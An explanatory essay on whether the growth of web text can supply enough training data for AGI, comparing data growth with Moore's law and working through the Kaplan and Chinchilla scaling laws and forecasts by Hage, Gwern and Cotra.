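# Would the growth of the web supply enough data for AGI? Online text compared with Moore's law

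## The argument that the web will grow fast enough

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, most of it copied from the web, and its predictions gradually improve. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and some forecasters expect the models to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as people.

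Bigger models have generally performed better, but they need more computing power and more text. Chip makers have increased computing power at a fairly steady exponential rate for decades, while text production follows no such schedule. Some forecasters have argued that this will not matter in the long run, because the internet also grows exponentially and will eventually hold enough text. Others reply that people write the text, and that neither the population nor the time each person has in a day doubles every few years.

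### Learning by prediction

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the piece that actually follows more probable. It repeats this billions of times. Since the text already contains the correct next piece, nobody has to label anything, and almost any web page can be used.

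The pieces, called tokens, are common words, parts of rarer words, and punctuation marks. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gives the rule of thumb that a token is about four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word. Other conversions are closer to 0.8 of a word.

*The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay by Gwern, explains why guessing the next token might teach a program something deep by tracing what it learns as its error falls. The error is measured in bits per character, roughly the amount of information the model still lacks about each character before seeing it. A program that guesses at random has an error of 8 bits. Learning how often each letter and space occurs brings that down to about 5, and learning which words exist brings it to 3 or 4. Associations between words take it below 3, and at around 2 bits the model's sentences start to make sense. People doing the same task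 manage about 0.7. The remaining gains are hard to get and tiny on average. For example, a model that learns to always match "she" to a woman's name, where before it guessed at random, improves by less than 0.02 bits per character. What it still has to learn after that includes cause and effect, common sense and how to follow an argument across pages.

Letter frequencies show up in every sentence, while an example where careful reasoning helps may turn up only once in many pages, so learning to reason could take vastly more text than learning letter frequencies. Gwern lists this among the old reasons for doubting the whole approach, which "might require more text than exists", but thought in 2020 that the newest model had largely answered such doubts.

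That model was GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes eight versions of it, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. The paper drew attention for two results. The largest version could pick up a new task, such as three-digit arithmetic or unscrambling words, from a handful of examples in its prompt. Prediction error also fell along a smooth curve as training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations spent on training) increased. By the formula Gwern took from the paper, each tenfold increase in compute cut the error by about a tenth, and the largest model showed no clear sign of leaving the curve. If the curve continued, reaching AGI might require no new ideas, only the same method with far more compute, data and parameters. Gwern and others call this the scaling hypothesis.

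### Chollet's objection and Hage's reply

In an August 2020 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *François Chollet*, the host asked Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, what a GPT model with 100 trillion parameters would be like. Chollet answered that the bottleneck would be training data, not the size of the model or the time needed to train it. He said OpenAI was already using a crawl of "basically the entire web", and that Google could find only incrementally more. He guessed that GPT-3 had used at least a hundred times as much data as its predecessor, and he did not think anyone could take another step of that size. The largest training sets now contain tens of trillions of words, according to Epoch AI's *Dataset size trend*, which is on the order of a hundred times what OpenAI used for GPT-3. Chollet also objected that more data would make the output more plausible without making it true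 or consistent, but only his point about supply matters here.

In the newsletter post *Scaling Hypothesis*, Johannes Hage (2021) addressed that point while estimating when AGI would arrive. He started from Gwern's estimate that human-level performance would take about 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, which he calculated would cost roughly $10 trillion at then-current prices. He then assumed that the compute needed to train a given model halves every 16 months, which lowers the cost to $1 billion by 2038. The calculation does not account for data, so Chollet's objection challenged it directly.

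Hage answered that developers could train on images and video as well as text. They could also train further on the text they already had, since GPT-3 had gone through its copy of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, only 0.44 times; he thought there was room for another 30- to 40-fold increase. He also wrote that data on the internet doubles about every five years, so given enough time "the training data bottleneck problem would solve itself".

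Hage misread the 0.44 figure when he wrote elsewhere in the post that GPT-3 had seen 44% of the internet. Brown and colleagues started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl and kept 570 gigabytes after filtering, about 410 billion tokens. GPT-3's training covered 0.44 of that filtered text. Chollet's "entire web" was therefore overstated, but Hage's reserve was also smaller than it looked, because OpenAI had already trained several times on the sources it valued most. It made 2.9 passes over a collection of pages that people had linked to and 3.4 over Wikipedia. Hage does not show how he got his factor of 30 or 40. With the same mixture of sources, it would mean 13 to 18 passes over the filtered crawl and more than a hundred over Wikipedia.

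The growth claim has a bigger gap. Hage admitted that he had found no source confirming that text in particular doubles every five years, but he thought it reasonable to assume that text grows at a similar rate to internet data as a whole. He has since put a note at the top of the post calling it "very outdated", so it would be unfair to treat it as his present opinion. The post is still useful because Hage stated openly an assumption that other people make without noticing.

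Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has made a similar argument. In the 2023 interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that his expectations went back to about 2001, when he read Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The book convinced him that computing power and the world's stock of data would both grow exponentially for decades, which would reward anyone who found an algorithm able to use both. He expected that in the 2020s developers would be able to train models on far more data than a person takes in over a lifetime, and he gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028. Legg's argument requires less growth in data than Hage's. The supply has to exceed a human lifetime's experience, which in his view it had already done by 2023, but it does not have to keep growing until AGI arrives, however much data that takes.

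### The premises on each side

Set out in steps, the optimistic argument runs like this:

1. Computing power doubles on a regular schedule.
2. A model needs some finite amount of data to reach AGI.
3. The content of the web also doubles on a regular schedule.
4. More web content means proportionally more usable training text.
5. Therefore the web will at some point hold enough text, and a shortage can only delay AGI.

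Forecasts of computing power usually rely on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. People often extend it to computing power in general and sometimes shorten the period to 18 months. The computing power used for AI has grown faster than that. According to a guest on the podcast Clearer Thinking, the growth came mainly from better chips until about 2012, when developers also began spending much more money. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes an estimate that, in the years just after that, compute in the largest training runs doubled every 3.5 months and grew more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every 18 months would have increased it 12-fold. Comparing the growth of data with Moore's law is therefore an easier test for the data than comparing it with the actual growth of AI computing.

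The conclusion does follow from the premises. Suppose AGI needs an amount of text *N*, the web now holds *S*, and the stock doubles every *d* years. Then the wait is

wait = *d* × log₂(*N* / *S*).

If AGI needed a thousand times the present stock of data, the stock would have to double about ten times, which would take 50 years at Hage's rate. So the argument that exponential growth will eventually supply enough data can be sound and still not help someone forecasting AGI for the 2030s.

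It is modest to assume that AGI needs a finite amount of data, but this leaves open how much. In the dialogue *Will scaling work*, a sceptic argues that extra sources and rereading the same text give one-off gains, while further scaling demands data that grows exponentially along with compute. The believer replies that if data is the only thing missing, a simple program could have reached AGI with a much bigger internet, which ought to astonish the sceptic. This is a fair point about how hard AGI is, but it doesn't resolve the shortage of data.

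The opposing argument begins from where text comes from:

1. People write nearly all the text on the web.
2. How much they write in a year depends on how many of them are online and how much each one writes.
3. The number of people online grows slowly and cannot exceed the population, and nobody's day gets longer.
4. Therefore the yearly output of text levels off, and the stock of text grows more and more slowly in percentage terms.

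Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, modelled this growth as the product of three quantities: world population, the share of people who use the internet, and the average amount of data each user produces. They took the first from United Nations projections, fitted a levelling-off curve to the second, and held the third constant "for simplicity". An optimist can dispute that last assumption. If each user somehow produced twice as much text every five years, Hage would get his doubling even with no new users.

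The two sides can agree about chips and about AGI needing a finite amount of data, but they disagree about whether text grows along with the rest of the web. Hage assumed that it does. According to the authorship argument, video, images and copies can make the web double repeatedly without a matching increase in the writing on it.

### Three kinds of growth

Much of the argument depends on whether the web's growth is exponential, linear or an S-curve. Growth is exponential when a quantity rises by the same percentage each year, and linear when it rises by the same amount. An S-curve looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. The table shows how 100 units of text would grow over 20 years under each pattern, with the numbers chosen so that all three double in the first five years.

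| | Exponential (doubles every 5 years) | Linear (adds 20 units a year) | S-curve (ceiling of 400 units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Year 5 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Year 10 | 400 | 300 | 300 |
| Year 15 | 800 | 400 | 360 |
| Year 20 | 1,600 | 500 | 386 |
| Time to go from 200 to 400 | 5 years | 10 years | never |

Someone who measured only at the start and in year 5 would report "doubles every five years" in all three cases, and would be right about those five years. Only the exponential column continues to double at that rate. With linear growth, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. A stock of text grows this way when a fixed number of people each add a fixed amount a year. At the table's linear rate, a thousandfold increase would take about 5,000 years, compared with 50 for exponential growth, and on the S-curve it would never happen.

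To convert an annual growth rate into a doubling time, the formula is

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + annual growth rate),

where ln is the natural logarithm and the rate is a fraction, so that 7% is 0.07. Growth of 41% a year gives a doubling time of two years, the pace of Moore's law. Hage's five years corresponds to about 15% a year. At 7% the doubling time is ten years, and at 1% it is seventy. Small differences in the rate add up quickly: over 20 years, doubling every two years multiplies a quantity by about 1,000, and doubling every five years multiplies it by 16. Saying that computing power and the web "both double" hides that gap, though how much the gap matters depends on how much extra text each increase in compute calls for.

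Testing the argument requires first defining "data", because network traffic, storage and text are different things and can grow at different rates. If data means text, the next questions are how much of it growing compute requires and whether a supply that doubles every five years would be enough. Estimating that supply requires knowing how much text exists, how much of it developers can use, how fast it has grown, and whether the number of people writing explains that growth. Comparing demand with supply gives a date when demand exceeds supply, and enough time has passed to check earlier forecasts of that date against events. The answer could still change because machines now write text too, which undercuts the premise that people are the authors, and because better training methods may get more out of existing text.

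## Choosing what to measure: networks, traffic, storage and text

A growth figure is relevant to training data only if an increase in it means more new writing that developers can copy. Counts of web pages and the words on them come close to measuring this, but the better-known claims that "the internet doubles" are about networks, traffic and storage.

### Networks

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, which engineers call autonomous systems. An internet provider, a university or a large company may run one. To pass data along, neighbouring networks send each other lists of the chains of networks that lead to each destination. Researchers can collect these lists and count the networks that appear in them.

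Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2008), in *Evolution of the Internet and its cores*, fitted an exponential curve to the number of networks from 2001 to 2006 and predicted that it would double every 5.32 years. Their abstract describes the growth as "obeying the famous Moore's law", although Moore's law is more than twice as fast, and news reports presented the result as a Moore's law for the size of the internet. The figure is close to the five-year doubling time Hage gave for data on the internet, but it doesn't support his claim, because counting networks doesn't measure how much data or text is online. The count rises when a bank sets up its own network to connect through two providers, even though this adds no text, and it could stay the same if Wikipedia added a million articles.

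Exponential growth in the number of networks did not last long either. In *Internet Topology over Time*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues counted 13,172 networks in 2002 and 34,055 in 2010. Between about 2,300 and 3,000 were added each year, so growth was closer to linear than to exponential, and the annual rate fell from 17% to under 8%. Doubling every 5.32 years from the 2006 count would have given about 38,200 networks by 2010, some 12% more than the actual count. At the last year's rate, the next doubling would take more than nine years. Five or six years of data were too few to distinguish linear from exponential growth.

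### Traffic

Traffic is the number of bytes that a network carries in a given time. In *The Emerging Digital Economy*, an April 1998 report from the US Commerce Department, Margherio, Henry and colleagues made the famous claim that internet traffic "has been doubling every 100 days". At that rate, traffic would grow more than twelvefold every year. Several pages later they attributed the estimate to UUNET, one of the largest operators of backbones (the long-distance links that join local networks). The Associated Press story opened with the number and credited it to "the government".

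Odlyzko (2010), a mathematician who had worked at AT&T, traced the claim in a message to a mailing list for network operators. The Commerce Department had taken it from a white paper by the company Inktomi, which credited Mike O'Dell of UUNET. A few days later, Odlyzko explained in another message that from 1997 to 2001 O'Dell and his colleague John Sidgmore had mostly been talking about capacity, meaning how much the links could carry, and only about UUNET's own links. At the end of 2000, O'Dell wrote that traffic was doubling each year while capacity grew eightfold.

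Simple arithmetic would have exposed the mistake. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* applies the popular version of the claim, that traffic doubled every three months, to the 15 terabytes a month that the US backbone carried at the end of 1994. Six years of such growth would multiply traffic by almost 17 million. Shared among 500 million users, that would be about 1.5 million bits per second for each user, day and night. Most people at the time had modems that carried at most 28,000 bits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

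Coffman and Odlyzko (1999), in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet*, found that Inktomi's data ended in 1996, which was the end of a short and very unusual burst. Their fuller series shows how unusual. According to Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, US backbone traffic rose from 1 terabyte a month in December 1990 to 16 in December 1994, which is one doubling a year. It then grew about a hundredfold in two years, to 1,500 terabytes, and afterwards returned to roughly one doubling a year, reaching 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes by the end of 2000. (They used "doubling" loosely, for anything between 70% and 150% a year, because the companies published so little.)

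Traffic surged because picture-heavy web pages made each user download more data, flat-rate plans tripled the time people spent online, and the number of users grew faster. Traffic could therefore grow a hundredfold without people writing a hundred times as much text.

Coffman and Odlyzko then proposed a "Moore's law" for traffic, with a natural rate of one doubling a year. They had decent evidence. On the link between the United States and SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, traffic grew at a steady 88% a year for almost five years, even when the operators doubled or tripled the link's capacity. They warned that their law was more fragile than the original because it depended directly on users' choices, but they thought it safest to assume the doubling would continue.

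In *The Growth Rate and the Nature of Internet Traffic*, Odlyzko (2017) wrote that his prediction of faster growth had proved wrong and that traffic in industrialised countries was growing by only 20 to 30% a year. He had relied on broadcast television moving to the internet, which happened slowly. Close to half the world's population was also already online, so the number of users could not keep growing fast for long. Ray Kurzweil, whose earlier book had persuaded Legg that data would grow exponentially, used Odlyzko's numbers in his chart *Internet Data Traffic, Bytes per Year*. The chart ends in 2004, so it misses most of the slowdown.

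Later figures fit the lower rate. Cisco, which makes network equipment, expected global traffic to reach 1.1 zettabytes a year by the end of 2016 and 2 zettabytes by 2019, according to Live Science's *How Big Is the Internet, Really?* (A zettabyte is a billion terabytes, or a thousand exabytes.) That is growth of about 22% a year. Brodsky (2026), in *International Internet Bandwidth Now Totals 2,259 Tbps*, reported that international traffic grew 24% a year between 2022 and 2026, doubling every 3.2 years. He added that AI had not yet caused a surge because it still generated negligible traffic compared with video streaming and social media.

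Even the lower rate is faster than Hage's, but it is a poor measure of the supply of text because traffic statistics count every delivery of the same item. If a million people open a news article, its bytes pass through the network a million times, and an archive that nobody opens adds nothing. Most of the bytes are also not text. The exchange operator DE-CIX (2026) reported that its platforms carried 79 exabytes in 2025, 16% more than the year before, and that traffic peaked on a night of Champions League football. It compared the year's total to 2.2 million years of football in full HD, which implies about 4 gigabytes an hour. At four bytes per token, the 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3 come to 1.2 terabytes, the same amount of data as roughly 290 hours of football.

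Total traffic can therefore grow at a very different rate from the writing within it. Coffman and Odlyzko reported that at the University of Waterloo in Canada, the volume of email and newsgroup messages grew twelvefold between 1994 and 2000, but its share of the university's internet traffic fell from a quarter to about 5%. Total traffic must have grown about sixtyfold, so using it to estimate the growth of messages would have overstated that growth by a factor of five.

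### Storage and the total of all data

Storage looks like a better candidate, because a training set comes from text that somebody has kept. The standard study is *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011), which covers 1986 to 2007. It estimates capacity by multiplying the number of devices of each kind, from paper books and vinyl records to hard disks and phones, by the amount of information each could hold, send or process. Storage capacity grew by 23% a year, two-way telecommunication by 28%, broadcasting by 6% and general-purpose computing by 58%.

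At those rates, storage doubles in about 40 months, telecommunication in about 34 months, broadcasting in about 12 years and computing in about 18 months. Hilbert and López give the 34- and 18-month figures per person, so the world totals must have doubled slightly faster because the population was growing.

This counts against the claim that data keeps up with computing. Over 21 years, computing power growing at 58% a year increases about 15,000-fold, while storage growing at 23% a year increases less than 80-fold. Even if every disk, tape and sheet of paper had held only usable text, the stock of text would have fallen behind computing power by a factor of nearly 200.

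In the slides *The Theory, Practice and Limits of Big Data for the Social Sciences*, Hilbert also gives a faster figure, a doubling time of 2.5 years for stored digital information. Digital storage can grow faster than storage as a whole because it has been replacing older media. Most of the world's stored information became digital only in the early 2000s, and by 2007 the share was 94%. Copying a shelf of videotapes to a hard disk, for example, increases digital storage without adding any content.

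The most quoted totals are broader still. IDC, a market-research firm, publishes a yearly estimate of all the data that people and machines create or copy. The storage company EMC sponsored it, though an IDC analyst told The Wall Street Journal (*The World's Information Explosion*, 2015) that the analysis was independent. IDC's total for 2007, 281 exabytes, measures something different from the 295 exabytes that Hilbert and López calculated for the same year, although the numbers are close. *A review of large-scale 'How much information?' inventories* (Hilbert, 2015) explains the difference. Hilbert and López estimated the capacity of storage devices, with the contents compressed as far as possible. IDC counted uncompressed data, covered about half as many technologies, and included messages in transit as well as stored files. Hilbert also collected headlines from coverage of such inventories,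 and one from 2011 described the world's data as "more than doubling every two years".

Video takes up most of these totals because cameras produce bytes much faster than writers do. At DE-CIX's rate for football, a camera recording in full HD produces over a million bytes a second, while someone typing 40 words a minute produces three or four.

Around 2001, the disk capacity that manufacturers shipped was about doubling every year. The researcher Michael Lesk had estimated in 1997 that the world's disks would soon have room for every book, film and recording ever made. Coffman and Odlyzko wrote in 2001 that there would "simply not be enough" books, films and music to fill the space after that, nor enough of what individuals make for themselves. They expected the rest to hold security video, readings from medical sensors, and duplicates, such as the hundreds of millions of copies of Windows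 98. This is essentially the authorship argument, applied to disk space rather than to AI training data.

However, when Hilbert (2014) divided the same data into text, images, audio and video in *What Is the Content of the World's Technologically Mediated Information*, he found that text had grown from 0.3% of the information flowing through the world's networks and broadcasts in 1986 to almost 30% in 2007. He had expected video to reduce text's share. His unit favours text because the best compression methods can shrink video by a factor of up to 60 and text by only about 7, but he used the same unit for every year, so it cannot explain the rise.

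Hilbert's definition of text probably explains much of it. He counted all letters and numbers in documents, archives and databases, which includes bank transactions and scientific measurements as well as prose. He cites an estimate that financial and credit card companies throw away 80 to 90% of the mostly alphanumeric data they generate. So the study is good evidence that text doesn't always shrink as a share of data, but weak evidence that people were writing much more. The trend also cannot continue for long, because a 30% share would reach 100% after little more than tripling.

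### Comparing the claims

The table converts the rates to doubling times. The three rows on storage, telecommunication and computing use Hilbert and López's annual rates.

| Quantity | Period | Doubling time | Relevance to training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately run networks | 2001–2006 | 5.3 years | None; a new network need not hold any new text |
| US backbone traffic | 1997–2000 | about 1 year | Very little; includes every repeat delivery |
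| International internet traffic | 2022–2026 | 3.2 years | Very little; same problem, with far more video |
| Telecommunication | 1986–2007 | 2.8 years | Very little; includes phone calls |
| Storage capacity | 1986–2007 | 3.3 years | A loose upper limit; includes empty space, video and copies |
| All data created or copied | around 2011 | under 2 years, by a headline | Includes new text, in an unknown and probably tiny share |
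| General-purpose computing | 1986–2007 | 1.5 years | None on supply; it drives the demand for text |

None of these doubling times can stand in for that of text. When someone offers a figure of this kind as evidence about training data, there are a few signs that it is the wrong one:

- It is in bytes when the question is about words. Hilbert cites an estimate that Americans took in 3.6 zettabytes of information outside work in 2008, containing 1,080 trillion words. That is more than three million bytes for every word. Japan's postal ministry met this problem in its surveys of the 1970s and early 1980s and switched to counting words, because bits made text look insignificant.
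- It treats copies as new material. One inventory put the unique information that the world produced in 2000 at about four exabytes. Hilbert and López's figure for the capacity to store and communicate information in that year is 1,200 exabytes, some 300 times as much, and it leaves room for every duplicate of the same song or film.
- It measures what people consume and presents that as what they create. The 3.6 zettabytes are consumption, so a programme that ten million households watch is in the total ten million times. Consumption also grows slowly, because it depends on people's time: between 1980 and 2008 the hours that Americans spent on it rose by 2.6% a year, and the bytes by 5.4%.
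- It extends a few unusual years far into the future. The number of modems in the United States grew by about 60% a year between 1965 and 1970, to just over 150,000. Coffman and Odlyzko worked out that the same rate would have given the country about 200 billion modems by the end of 2000.

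## Working out how much data growing computing power calls for

A developer who gets ten times as much computing power can train a bigger model, train on more text, or do some of both. How much more text the developer needs depends on that choice. If nearly all the extra computing power should go into bigger models, chips could improve for decades before anyone needed much more text. Researchers published very different estimates of the best split in 2020 and 2022, and Hage's forecast holds only under the 2020 estimate.

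### From computing power to tokens

To predict a token, a model performs about two arithmetic operations for each of its parameters, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The compute for a whole training run is therefore

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, comes out at 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. That agrees with the 3,640 petaflop/s-days that Gwern gives for it, since one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

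Many combinations of *N* and *D* require the same amount of compute. Researchers call the one with the lowest prediction error compute-optimal. To find it, they train many small models and fit a scaling law, a formula that relates error to model size, data and compute.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimated how much data a given amount of compute calls for, using models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and up to 23 billion tokens of text. They concluded that a developer should train a very large model and stop well before its error levels off. The best model size grew as *C*^0.73, where *C* is compute, and the best amount of data only as *C*^0.27, so ten times the compute called for less than twice the text. Developers acted accordingly, making models larger without adding text. Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters,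 trained on the same 300 billion tokens as GPT-3, and a 530-billion-parameter model from 2022 used slightly fewer.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise with more than 400 models, some of them ten times larger than Kaplan's largest. They estimated the best split in three ways. They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which had the lowest error at each level of compute. They also fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each, which gave a valley-shaped curve with the best size at the bottom. Finally, they fitted all the results to the formula

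error = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β.

*E* is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict the next word perfectly. The second term comes from too few parameters and the third from too little data. The best amount of data grew as *C* to the power 0.50, 0.51 or 0.54, depending on the method. Parameters and tokens should therefore grow in roughly equal proportion, and the best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter.

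The same team then tested the prediction by training a model called Chinchilla with Gopher's compute budget but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and did better in 51 of the subjects.

The two laws disagree largely because of how Kaplan and colleagues ran their experiments. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, Kaplan's team used the same schedule for lowering the learning rate in every run, whatever its length. That made short runs look worse than they needed to, and hid how well a smaller model could do with a schedule matched to its data. Most of the team's models were also very small, and their parameter counts left out the parameters that store the vocabulary, which make up a large share of a small model. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) tested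 these last two points. It started from the Chinchilla formula, restricted it to Kaplan's model sizes, counted parameters as Kaplan did, and got exponents close to Kaplan's. So Kaplan's 2020 law looks like what the 2022 Chinchilla law would produce at small scale, and the Chinchilla law is the better guide to large models.

With 20 tokens per parameter, *N* is *D* / 20, and the compute formula becomes

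*D* = √(20*C* / 6).

The amount of data needed grows as the square root of compute. By this rule, GPT-3's compute would have been better used to train a model of about 51 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens, 3.4 times as much text as OpenAI used. In a widely read 2022 post, *chinchilla's wild implications*, the blogger nostalgebraist concluded that language models were now limited by data rather than model size. In *First principles on AI scaling*, the blogger dynomight calculated from the fitted formula that limited data caused more than 80% of the removable error of GPT-3 and Gopher, and that no amount of compute would have let a model trained on GPT-3's text match Google's later model PaLM.

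### How fast the demand grows

The square-root relationship supports the optimistic case, because data has to double only once for every two doublings of compute. The supply of text therefore does not need to grow as fast as computing power does under Moore's law. The table shows how fast data must grow under each scaling law at several rates of growth in compute.

| Growth of training compute | Data needed under the 2022 law | Data needed under the 2020 law |
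|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 24 months | 19% a year (doubles in 4 years) | 10% a year (7.4 years) |
| Doubles every 18 months | 26% a year (3 years) | 13% a year (5.6 years) |
| Grows 2.6-fold a year | 61% a year (1.5 years) | 29% a year (2.7 years) |
| Grows fourfold a year | 100% a year (1 year) | 45% a year (1.9 years) |

The first two rows are the usual versions of Moore's law. The third is how much total AI computing capacity grew over the past year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page in November 2026. The fourth is roughly how fast compute in the largest training runs has grown since 2010.

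Hage's five-year doubling time for data, or growth of about 15% a year, falls between the rates the two laws require. Under the 2020 law, it could support compute that doubles every 16 months (5 years × 0.27), which is enough for either version of Moore's law and matches the rate at which he expected training to get cheaper. Under the 2022 law, it could support a doubling only every two and a half years, slightly slower than Moore's law and much slower than the actual growth of AI training compute.

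If online text grows more slowly than the demand for it, developers won't run short straight away, because they begin with text they have not yet used. How long this reserve lasts depends on its size and on the two growth rates.

The rule also probably understates demand. Twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest error for a fixed training budget, but developers also pay to run the finished model, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers therefore often train small models on far more text than the rule gives. At 200 tokens per parameter, the same compute would use about three times as much text. Training sets have grown about 2.9-fold a year, faster than the square root of compute.

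### The 2038 forecast under each law

The 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute in Hage's forecast comes to about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Under the 2020 law, data grows by a factor of 2.2 million^0.27, or about 52, so the model would need around 15 trillion tokens. Under the 2022 law, it would need √(20 × 7 × 10²⁹ / 6), or about 1,500 trillion tokens, which is 5,000 times GPT-3's training data. The growth in computing power accounts for a factor of about 1,480, the square root of 2.2 million. The remaining factor of 3.4 arises because GPT-3 was trained on too little text. Under this law, the model would have about 76 trillion parameters, close to the size of the 100-trillion-parameter model that Chollet said would run short of data.

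If the supply of data doubles every five years, it grows about 12-fold between 2020 and 2038. Multiplying that by the 30- to 40-fold reserve that Hage assumed gives 360 to 480 times GPT-3's data.

| | 2020 law | 2022 law |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed, relative to GPT-3's | 52 times | 5,000 times |
| Data available by 2038, on Hage's assumptions | 360 to 480 times | 360 to 480 times |
| Result in 2038 | At least 7 times more than needed | 10 to 14 times too little |
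| Year in which supply reaches the need | 2022 to 2024 | 2055 to 2057 |

The argument holds easily under the 2020 law, the best available when Hage wrote in early 2021. The need was for 52 times as much data and the reserve was 40 times, so just two years' growth would have closed the gap, and Hage had good reason to treat data as a minor obstacle.

Under the 2022 law, even if text doubles every five years, there won't be enough of it until nearly two decades after the computing power is available. That is too late to support a forecast of AGI in the late 2030s. The shortfall would be worse on the faster schedule that Gwern also considered, in which compute kept doubling every 3.4 months and reached the same level in 2027. By then the supply of text would be only about 80 to 105 times GPT-3's data.

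The 2038 date could still be right if algorithms improve enough. The forecast assumes that training becomes 10,000 times cheaper, and according to Gwern, the trend behind it includes algorithmic progress as well as cheaper hardware. If better algorithms achieved the same performance with fewer operations, the training run would take less than 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP and, by the square-root rule, would need less text. To bring that need down to Hage's figure for supply, algorithms would have to account for a factor of between 110 and 190 out of the 10,000. That is quite possible, though saving compute doesn't always save text. The forecast would then be right because of better training methods as well as the growth of the web.

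### Where the 2.2 million comes from

The test takes the figure of 2.2 million as given, but that figure is uncertain. Gwern derived it in a footnote, after the warning "if we irresponsibly extrapolate". He had a formula for how GPT-3's error falls with compute, but he also needed a human's error on the same text and could find no measurement of it. Scattered results on other tests suggested to him that GPT-3's error was about twice a person's, so he used the formula to calculate how much compute would halve GPT-3's error.

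Because the error falls so slowly, a small change in this guess greatly changes the compute and data needed. If a person's error is two-thirds of GPT-3's instead of half, the formula gives only about 4,700 times GPT-3's compute and, under the 2022 law, about 230 times its data, which is within Hage's supply. If the fraction is two-fifths, the data needed is almost 48,000 times GPT-3's.

Combining this figure with the 2022 law raises another problem. Gwern's formula lets the error fall towards zero, while the Chinchilla formula has a floor, *E*, which dynomight gives as 1.69. GPT-3's error was about 1.73 in the same kind of unit. The two teams used different texts and vocabularies, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but they show how much the choice of formula matters. If the floor for GPT-3's text were anywhere near its actual error, no amount of data could halve that error. A person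 couldn't reach half that error either, so the target would be wrong.

### Other estimates of the data AGI would take

Most other forecasters have also estimated compute first, with data following from it.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used the human brain as a guide to what "transformative" AI would require, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In the group of scenarios she favoured, the model performs about as many operations per second as the brain, or somewhat more, and has about 300 trillion parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. She estimated from earlier machine-learning results that a model with *P* parameters needs about 1,700 × *P*^0.8 data points, which is about 650 trillion for a model of this size.

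How much text this means depends on what counts as a data point. Cotra defined a data point by the "effective horizon", roughly how long a model has to act before its trainers can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. For predicting text, the horizon may be as short as one token, in which case the model would need 650 trillion tokens, a bit less than half the 2022-law figure for Hage's model. For learning new skills as efficiently as people do, she thought the horizon might be months or years, because evolution selected for that ability over whole generations. She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. Depending on its length, her median estimate of compute ranges from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP.

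At the long end of the range, where each training example is a year-long record of someone working, the web hardly matters because nobody could collect the 650 trillion examples needed. Cotra imagined that the data would come from many copies of an AI competing and cooperating in simulated worlds. These simulations would need a great deal of computing power, but their data would not depend on how much people write.

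Her full range is wider. Epoch AI's visual summary of the report lists a median of 10²⁸ FLOP if training an AI resembles one person growing up, and 10⁴¹ FLOP if it resembles the whole evolution of animals with neurons. She gave these two possibilities weights of 5% and 10%, respectively. All these compute estimates assume 2020 algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a later review which found that she had underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with algorithmic progress.

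In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) asked how much compute it would take to train a model whose writing an expert could not tell from a person's. They assumed that a model able to imitate skilled work at length must be able to do it. Their method, which Epoch AI calls the "direct approach", does not rely on comparisons with biology. Each token of a model's output contains a little evidence that a person did not write it. The closer the model's error is to the lowest possible error, the weaker that evidence, and the more tokens a judge must read to be confident. If a model must write a whole scientific paper without being detected, for example, one can work out how close its error must get to that minimum, then use the Chinchilla formula to find the compute needed.

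Two of the inputs are little more than guesses. Barnett and Besiroglu averaged the opinions of Epoch staff and assumed that a human judge needs between 10 and 290 times as much text as a perfect one, and that the model must pass as human for between about 3,000 and 140,000 tokens. Each range covers the middle 70% of its distribution. The resulting estimate was so wide that they had to correct it, because it gave some probability to levels of compute that developers had already reached without producing transformative AI. They present the result as a soft upper limit, since a model can be good at a task without doing it the way a person does. A program can play excellent Go, for example, in a style that is clearly not human. They state the limit in FLOP and don't convert it to tokens. By the square-root rule, a hundredfold uncertainty about compute means a tenfold uncertainty about text.

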